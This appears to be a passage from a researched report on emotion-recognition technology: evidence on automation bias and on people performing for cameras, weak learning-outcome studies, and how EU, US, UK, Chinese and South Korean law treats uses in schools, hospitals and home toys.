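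Moxie, a robot that the American company Embodied sold for children aged five to ten, used a camera to read their expressions. An app also reported the child's social and emotional progress to parents. A parent might consult the app instead of asking the child, though this too is only plausible. The upset that families did describe came from Embodied's announcement in December 2024 that it was closing and that the robots would stop working. Parents had to explain to their children why they were losing a companion.

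In a care home, staff may rely on the reading instead of a relative's account. Suppose a daughter says that her father goes quiet when his back hurts, but the tablet shows "no pain". A nurse who has never met him has to decide which to believe.

Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, describes a measure of it that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. The measure counts the cases in which someone judges correctly, then switches to a wrong answer after seeing the system's. If a nurse correctly thinks that 20 silent residents are in pain, the software reports no pain in any of them, and she changes her mind about 5, her rate of wrong deference is 25 per cent. A fair test would also count the residents whose pain she missed and the software found.

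Clinicians can defer heavily to AI suggestions, even wrong ones. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group chose the correct category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. In another 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. Showing them which parts of each patient's X-ray the model had relied on hardly helped.

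Other studies found less deference. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies that found no bias, experts did tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. The mammogram results show that experts can also be biased, but experiments on online workers probably exaggerate how readily an experienced nurse would defer.

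People are also more likely to defer to a reading when disagreeing takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. On a ward, accepting "no pain" may take one tap, while disputing it could mean examining the resident, phoning his daughter and writing a note.

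None of these experiments used emotion readings, and none tested teachers. Deference to emotion software could be more persistent, because a nurse may never learn that a silent resident was in pain, while a radiologist who follows bad advice may later see a biopsy result and become more careful. But people have strong impressions of faces, which may make them more willing to overrule the software. In Hangzhou, the teacher who glanced at the screen didn't act on it, and one pupil said the class didn't look at it often. An experiment with recorded patients and deliberately wrong readings could show whether nurses or therapists are equally sceptical.

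### People who perform for the camera

The best-documented harm is that people change their behaviour because a system is scoring them. One pupil in Hangzhou had not "dared to be absent-minded in class" since the cameras arrived, and the school's vice principal said that pupils were adapting their behaviour. But some pupils found that the system rated them as focused if they just stared straight ahead. Chinese academics worry that children will develop "performative personalities" and feign interest because it counts towards their record.

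ARTICLE 19 notes that none of the few pupils who have given interviews about these systems supported them. At a school in Inner Mongolia, pupils unplugged Hanwang's cameras the day before their final exams. The Digital Futures Commission's *Automated empathy in education* says that pupils feign interest and game the system, but cites ARTICLE 19 for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

The argument has recently started again over university students. In November 2026 a screenshot from Nanjing University spread online, showing a lecture with 95 students present and a "heads-up rate" of 92.63 per cent, or 88 students. China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) reports that the university installed the 31-million-yuan system in 113 rooms to assess teaching and engagement. The system reportedly tracks faces, posture and movement, and flags "sensitive words" in discussions, but it does not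 appear to score emotions. The blogger Ye Kefei objected that a student looking down may be concentrating on a textbook while one looking up is daydreaming. He predicted that students would worry about their posture and try to game the algorithm, much as the pupils who stared straight ahead had already done.

Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, tested how 132 Australian university students reacted to emotion monitoring. The students watched six videos of imaginary learning software that either displayed a hint or called a teacher over when a student was struggling. Two videos gave no sign of a camera. In the other four, the researchers said that the system was tracking the student's gaze or reading emotions from the face. The table gives average agreement with three statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

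| Statement | Hint, no sensing mentioned | Hint, with sensing | Teacher, no sensing mentioned | Teacher, with sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I feel anxious about using the system | 2.22 | 3.93 | 3.84 | 4.50 |
| It is uncomfortable to think I am observed | 2.56 | 4.11 | 3.96 | 4.55 |
| I fear making mistakes | 2.33 | 3.54 | 3.68 | 4.10 |

Students disliked gaze tracking as much as emotion reading. One said having to act attentive would be more distracting. Another, who is autistic, said unusual expressions and eye contact would attract unnecessary attention. These systems may therefore give the worst scores to people who are least able to act as expected, and miss people who hide their feelings well.

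The students were imagining the software, so their answers are predictions. They also always saw the two videos without sensing first, which may have made the camera seem more intrusive when it appeared. The large difference between a hint and a teacher doesn't have that weakness, because those two came in random order. This difference suggests that even a kind response to a false alarm has a downside, since a teacher who walks over to ask whether a pupil is all right may embarrass her in front of the class.

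Adults at university can at least object or stay away. Privacy International's *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, which collects examples from around the world, argues that children can't meaningfully consent to such surveillance. A Hanwang technician said the company suggests that schools get students' consent, but can do nothing if they don't.

Some psychiatric wards in England use Oxevision, a camera system that measures pulse and breathing and alerts staff to certain movements. It doesn't score emotions, but some patients have said that being watched in their bedrooms made them more distressed or paranoid. If a ward did score emotions, patients who wanted to go home would have a reason to smile at the camera, and staff could then discharge someone who was still in danger.

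Some people may also be more open when a machine scores them. The University of Southern California built a virtual interviewer that tracked people's expressions and posture to help screen for depression and trauma. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues told some participants that the interviewer was fully automated and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and showed sadness more intensely. This was a research interview that didn't affect treatment, and patients might be more guarded if the score affected their medication or discharge. In remote therapy, patients might become more open or more guarded, depending on who sees the readings.

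### Whether a learning platform improved participation

Developers often justify emotion monitoring by its effect on learning. In *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments* (2025), Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora added emotion detection to Moodle, a common learning platform, and studied 150 students aged 18 to 25 at a university in Ecuador. The software analysed students' faces, voices and writing on their own devices, so the raw recordings stayed there. Students received encouraging messages or study suggestions, and teachers saw a summary for the class.

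The researchers compared the semester before the system arrived with a semester after it. The average engagement score, based on forum activity, submitted work and requests for feedback, rose from 67.5 to 77.6 per cent, a relative increase of 15 per cent. Average grades rose from 71.2 to 79.7 per cent, a relative increase of 12 per cent. In the discussion section, the researchers say that the results do not establish a causal relationship, partly because they ran no significance tests. They nevertheless conclude that the system had "a measurable impact on student outcomes".

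Chance is probably not the main problem. If all 150 students counted in both semesters, the reported spread in grades (standard deviations of 7.4 and 6.1) gives a standard error for the difference of about:

$$\sqrt{\frac{7.4^2}{150} + \frac{6.1^2}{150}} \approx 0.8$$

A rise of 8.5 points is more than ten times that, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But the paper describes no control group, so the cause of the rise is unclear. If the students were the same in both semesters, they had probably moved on to different courses and gained experience, and if the courses were the same, the students were different. Exams and marking may have changed too. Teachers also used the stress readings to adjust workloads during midterms, and lighter work could raise grades even if the readings were inaccurate.

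The engagement score is also a doubtful measure of learning, because the system sent messages through Moodle and analysed what students wrote there, which may have led them to post more without learning more. In the paper, students whom the system classed as motivated had an average grade of 85 per cent, against 65 per cent for those it classed as frustrated, but low grades could easily have caused the frustration.

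Even a real improvement would be weak evidence that reading faces helped, because the paper lists only happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust and contempt as detected from faces, while "motivation" and "anxiety" came from students' writing. A better test would randomly give half the students messages triggered by emotion readings, and the other half the same messages triggered by something simpler, such as a missed deadline.

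Jie and Li (2026), in *Design of interactive feedback system for university online education classroom*, credit a similar system with tripling interaction between students within a 30-minute interval and improving performance by about 10 per cent. Half an hour is too short to show whether the increase in interaction would last once the tool was no longer new.

### The case for using the readings

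Defenders can fairly answer that unnoticed distress also causes harm. Lam, a former teacher, started 4 Little Trees because she had sometimes learned that students were struggling only when their exam results arrived. Ka Tim Chu, a vice principal who used it, told CNN that it reduced his administrative work. Unlike a teacher, the software can monitor every pupil in a large class. In the American study, teachers overlooked many children with signs of depression, so some children could benefit from additional monitoring.

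Teachers in the Moodle study said the system helped them notice disengagement or anxiety early, even in students who hadn't mentioned it. Nobody reported checking these impressions against what the students felt. Still, this way of using the system makes the most sense, because the teacher treats the reading as a reason to look and then asks the student what is wrong.

The evidence is better for a different use, in which the child controls the device. In 2019 Catalin Voss and colleagues published a randomised trial with 71 autistic children aged six to twelve. Some wore smart glasses that named the emotions on other people's faces, to help them practise with their families. Their social skills improved more than those of children who received only their usual therapy. Parents rated the children and knew which group their child was in, which may have inflated the benefit. The glasses read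 the family's faces, not the child's, so a mistake was much less likely to lead to a decision about the child.

Whether a reading stays a prompt depends on how the school uses it. He Shanyun, an education researcher at Zhejiang University, thinks pupils would perform less for the cameras if schools didn't tie the results to rewards or discipline. Making the notices in Hangzhou disappear after three minutes was therefore sensible, but using A, B and C grades was not, because people tend to treat a grade as a verdict.

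Much of the benefit may be possible without a camera. The Australian students were fairly happy with hints until they learned that a system was watching them. A learning platform can already detect that a pupil has been stuck on one question for ten minutes, and 4 Little Trees records response times and marks as well as faces. If 4 Little Trees does help pupils, the response times and marks may be the reason.

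Researchers have given little attention to how schools should use such tools. Van Tuong (2026), in *The Policy Deficit in AI x Social-Emotional Learning Research*, reviewed 65 papers on AI and social-emotional learning and found that nearly three-quarters mentioned no policy implications. *Inclusive Emotion Technologies* (2024), a study of deaf and hard-of-hearing learners, notes that efforts to build ethical emotion software for online learning rarely include underserved learners.

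Alerts could help patients most at night, but a care home that needs a camera because it has too few staff to check on residents may also have too few to answer the alerts.

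## Which uses are banned, restricted or allowed

The EU's AI Act, the most detailed set of rules on emotion recognition, regulates it mainly by where and why people use it, and much less by how accurate the software is. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned schools from using cameras to find out which pupils are unhappy, but it does not ban care homes from using the same cameras on their residents.

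### The European ban

The EU AI Act prohibits companies from selling, and anyone from using, AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out.

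The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for the ban. The first is that emotion recognition has limited reliability, lacks specificity and generalises poorly. The second is that workers and pupils have little power to refuse it. Reliability, specificity and generalisability are three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set out, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) refers to their review in a footnote.

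The ban seems to stop at schools and workplaces because lawmakers expected benefits in medicine that they didn't expect in a classroom. Both reasons for the ban also apply to a care home, where the software is no more reliable and a resident with dementia has less power to refuse than an office worker.

### What counts as an emotion

The European Commission wants regulators to interpret "emotion" broadly, so a vendor can't escape the ban by saying its software detects an angry "attitude". But the Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting an expression without inferring an emotion from it, so software can count how often a newsreader smiles without being classed as emotion recognition, as long as it doesn't conclude that she is happy.

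The ban also applies only to inferences from biometric data, which here includes faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm, but not the content of what someone writes. If the Ecuadorian university that added emotion detection to Moodle were in the EU, it would have to stop analysing faces and voices, but could still look for anxiety in students' forum posts.

These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But they show how regulators are likely to interpret it at first.

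### How narrow the medical exception is

According to the European Commission, a school can't justify monitoring pupils for unhappiness by saying that it protects their mental health. The Commission limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices, and says that a system for detecting depression or burnout in a school or workplace would remain illegal. Monitoring general well-being or stress doesn't count as therapeutic use.

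Even a use that qualifies must be strictly necessary. The school or employer must consider whether something less intrusive would work, and can't reuse the data for another purpose. The Commission's examples of acceptable uses include helping autistic students. That would probably cover smart glasses that name other people's emotions, if the glasses were a certified device.

"Safety" means protecting life and health, not property. This could arguably cover the aggression detectors that American schools have installed. Inferring from a pupil's voice that he is about to become violent is emotion recognition, but preventing violence protects health. A European school would have to show that the detector was necessary, which would be difficult if it reacted to coughing and missed screams, as ProPublica found the American ones did.

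### High-risk systems and the duty to inform

The Act allows emotion recognition outside schools and workplaces but classes it as high-risk. Developers will have to manage risks, use training data that represents the people concerned, state how accurate the system is, and design it so that staff can oversee it and guard against automation bias. These requirements are sensible for a care home, given how badly some models perform on older faces. However, the Act doesn't specify what "accurate" means for an emotion. Unless technical standards do, a developer may be able to report only how well the system agrees with onlookers' labels.

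Those duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

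Since August, any organisation using a permitted emotion recognition system has had to tell the people exposed to it, with an exception for some police work. The European Union's amendment did not delay this duty. It gives extra time only for a related duty, marking AI-generated content, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duty to notify people covers children and also applies when software analyses a recording later. The notice must be clear, accessible to people with disabilities, and given no later than the first exposure. A man with advanced dementia could still receive a lawful notice without understanding it. The notice need not explain why the system is there, and giving it doesn't make an otherwise illegal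 use lawful. The duty doesn't give anyone a right to refuse, though data protection law may.

The exemption for older systems is a bigger gap. A developer that puts a product on the market before December 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company that substantially redesigns its 2026 software to read older faces better might therefore become subject to duties it could have avoided by leaving the software alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

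### A camera that flags unhappy pupils

The EU ban clearly covers a school camera that detects sadness in students' faces, because sadness is an emotion, a face is biometric data and a school is an education institution. The ban applies to both the company that sells the camera for this purpose and the school that uses it. It applies even if the school wants to help students, since the European Commission lists assessing their well-being among the prohibited uses. The Commission also lists inferring students' interest and attention, so Hangzhou's grades for attentiveness would be illegal in the EU if the system based them on faces or posture.

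Small changes to the product could make it legal, though. A system that only counted raised heads, like the one reported at Nanjing University, might be allowed because it detects a visible movement, but not if someone used the count to infer attention. A camera that flagged tired pupils could also be legal because it would be reporting a physical state. Likewise, a system could lawfully alert the teacher that the boy with the unnoticed fever was ill, but not that he was miserable.

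The ban also applies online. A school may not require its pupils to use a language-learning app that infers their emotions, though an adult may use the same app at home.

### A hospital pain monitor

Pain isn't an emotion under the EU AI Act, so a hospital camera that scores pain in patients who can't speak isn't covered by the ban, the rules on high-risk emotion recognition, or the duty to tell people about emotion recognition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) repeat the exclusion of pain and fatigue.

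The monitor can still be high-risk as a medical device. This second route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one (Slaughter and May, *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines*). The product must also require assessment by an outside body (Jones Day, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026), which EU medical device law generally requires for software that informs treatment decisions. The AI Act's duties would then apply in addition to that law (Eglovitch, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, 2026), but only from August 2028.

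If the maker adds a second score for fear, the monitor becomes an emotion recognition system, the hospital has to inform patients at once, and the stricter duties apply eight months earlier. The law thus depends on a distinction between pain and emotion that the software may not make well, since the pain index gives the same total to a man in pain and a man who is angry. Developers also have a reason to call the output "pain" whatever the camera is detecting. Reviewers should therefore check whether the device responds to frightened patients who aren't in pain.

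A system that scores patients' fear would also score the nurses, for whom the ward is a workplace. The European Commission accepts that a system aimed at patients may sometimes scan employees, but says the hospital must take steps to avoid this and make sure employees aren't harmed by it. The Commission says the ban doesn't cover care robots or doctors who use emotion recognition during an examination.

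### A toy that reads a child's face at home

A robot like Moxie, which read children's expressions and reported their progress to parents, would be legal in a European home because a home is neither a school nor a workplace. From December 2027 it would count as high-risk because it infers emotions from faces. It would still be high-risk if only the family saw the readings, since the European Commission's draft classes a smartwatch that monitors mood as high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results.

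It is less clear who has to tell a child that a robot is reading her emotions. The duty to inform falls on whoever uses the system, but the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, including parents. The manufacturer must also make sure the child is told, in language suited to her age, that she is talking to an AI. So a five-year-old might know that her robot is a machine but not that it is designed to detect sadness.

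The manufacturer may have to tell her that too, if it collects the readings for its own purposes. One of the European Commission's examples is a computer game that shows players a message before it starts, saying that it records their faces and captures their emotions. This suggests that a company running such a service can't always rely on parents to give the notice.

The Act bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age in ways likely to cause significant harm, so a toy that used its emotion readings to exploit a child could be illegal even at home. A robot programmed to beg a girl not to switch it off when she looked lonely might fall under this ban, but proving the harm would be difficult. If a nursery school used the same robot in its lessons, the ban on emotion recognition in education would apply.

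### The United States

American law has no general equivalent of the European ban. The closest is an Illinois law on AI in therapy, which took effect in August 2025. It bars licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, talk to clients as a therapist would, or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation can be fined up to $10,000.

The clause on emotions is broader than the European ban in that it isn't limited to biometric data. It would seem to cover a therapist who used software to look for despair in a client's emails. The prohibition applies even if the client consents or there is evidence that the software works. But the law's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so a psychiatrist could apparently use a tool that a psychologist could not.

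The EU bans emotion recognition in schools but lets clinicians use it, while Illinois bans it in therapy and has no similar ban for classrooms. Both bans respond to reasonable worries. A pupil can't easily leave the classroom, and a therapy client may start to trust a score more than her own sense of what she feels.

Illinois also has the best-known American law on biometrics, passed in 2008. Private companies need written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. But the law doesn't cover government agencies or the contractors working for them, which probably excludes most cameras in state schools. It also exempts information captured from patients in health care.

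Other rules protect children's data more than they regulate emotion reading. New York banned facial recognition in schools in 2023, but the ban covers technology that identifies pupils, so a camera that classified moods without identifying anyone might be legal. Another New York law, in force since June 2025, restricts what online services can do with the data of under-18s. Federal law generally requires companies to get a parent's permission before collecting data online from children under 13. That would cover most talking toys, but parents who give permission still have no way of knowing whether a toy reads children's faces correctly.

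### What medical device review tests

A pain app has to pass more checks than a mood app. The US regulator, the FDA, reviews whether a device is safe and effective for the use its maker claims, and can restrict who uses it and on whom, as it did with PainChek. This review is much closer to a test of accuracy than any check required for an emotion-recognition camera in a school.

But the review usually compares the device with an accepted method, such as an observer's checklist, and not with what happens to patients' pain afterwards. A doctor can also still try a device authorised for one group on another.

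A company can often avoid FDA review by making no claim about a disease, because the agency generally leaves low-risk "general wellness" products alone. Software sold to detect depression is a medical device, but much the same software sold to help residents "understand their mood" may not be, even though staff could respond to both products' readings in the same way.

### Britain, China and South Korea

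In October 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, warned organisations against using emotion analysis. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said the technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever" and that he had not seen any that met the requirements of data protection law. The office threatened to investigate organisations that used them irresponsibly on vulnerable people.

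The guidance published in February 2024 was narrower than the warning. It covers biometric recognition, meaning the use of faces or voices to identify people, and leaves emotion classification for later. Britain has no specific ban on emotion recognition, so a school would have to justify a camera that reads emotions under general data protection law, which protects health data more strictly than most other data. A pain score is plainly health data, but a classroom label such as "bored" may not be. This is almost the reverse of the EU's AI Act, which is stricter about classrooms than about medical uses.

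China restricts facial recognition but doesn't ban emotion recognition. Its rules of June 2025 require organisations to get consent, including a parent's consent for children under 14, and forbid facial recognition devices in private spaces such as changing rooms. Because the rules apply to technology that identifies people, they would presumably cover a classroom system that puts pupils' names on a screen, but might not cover one that only charts the mood of the class. For AI companions, however, China's internet regulator proposed in December 2025 that providers should assess users' emotions so that they could step in when someone was in extreme distress.

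South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, has no list of banned uses. It imposes extra duties on "high-impact" AI, including medical devices and systems that evaluate school pupils. A camera that graded pupils' attention would probably count as high-impact, but a mood display that didn't affect grades might not. Companies must tell users in advance about high-impact AI, but a school could still use it.

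### What companies withdrew, and what came back

In June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering emotion recognition to new customers of its face-analysis service and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. This went further than any law then required. Microsoft had described facial expressions of emotion as universal a few years earlier, but it now cited the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are, the difficulty of generalising from faces across regions and groups, and privacy concerns.

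Microsoft made an exception for accessibility, allowing Seeing AI, its app for blind people, to keep describing the expressions of people nearby. This use is easier to defend than a classroom camera because the blind user is in the conversation and can ask the other person if a description seems doubtful.

Other companies made smaller changes. HireVue, which sells video interviews to employers, announced in 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. Amazon kept emotion labels in its Rekognition service but warned customers in its documentation that the labels describe only how a face looks, not what the person feels. That warning is accurate, but it sits awkwardly with labels such as "sad", which normally describe feelings.

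Vision-language models have since made emotion recognition available again. A developer only needs to ask a question such as "How does this child feel?" about a picture, and the model will usually answer. These general models have no separate emotion feature like the one Microsoft could switch off.

The companies behind these models rely on usage policies instead. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, a rule that closely follows the European ban. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 forbids tracking a person's emotional state without consent. Neither policy rules out a mood monitor in a care home, though Anthropic's requires consent. Both are hard to enforce, since a photograph of a girl at a desk doesn't show whether her teacher or her mother uploaded it.

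European law classifies these systems by the finished product. A company that turns a general model into a mood monitor for care homes takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system, even if it did no training itself. The law is harder to apply when a nurse asks a chatbot about a resident, because nobody designed or sold the chatbot for that purpose.

### A ban or approval use by use

Campaigners have wanted a much broader ban than the EU adopted. In 2021, ARTICLE 19 called for a ban on developing, selling and using emotion recognition anywhere. The EU's data protection authorities proposed a general ban the same year, with exceptions for some health and research uses. The alternative is to approve each use separately, as regulators do with medical devices.

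The case for a ban rests partly on harm that better accuracy would not prevent. Pupils in Hangzhou stared straight ahead because a camera was scoring them, and a perfectly accurate camera would give them even more reason to do so. A ban is also easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to find out what the system does. To approve a system, a regulator would need good evidence of what the people in the test felt, and that evidence doesn't exist for most emotions.

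Supporters of approval can reply that this argument is much weaker for pain. Babies don't fake expressions for a camera, and researchers can check a pain reading against a known injury or the effect of a painkiller. A general ban might deprive patients who can't speak of a useful tool because of what happened in classrooms. Bans also create odd distinctions, such as allowing a school to look for tiredness but not sadness.

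One weakness of approval is that products spread beyond the use a regulator approved. A hospital that buys a pain monitor for sedated patients will still have a camera above the bed when they wake up, and the software could also report their mood. To prevent this, the regulator would have to restrict how the hospital uses the device as well as what the company claims for it.

The European rules combine a ban on emotion recognition in classrooms with approval requirements for high-risk uses. The ban is better justified, since schools have other ways to notice that a pupil is struggling. The approval requirements are weaker because they are still a year or more away and don't clearly require developers to test their software against anything except onlookers' opinions of what a person feels.
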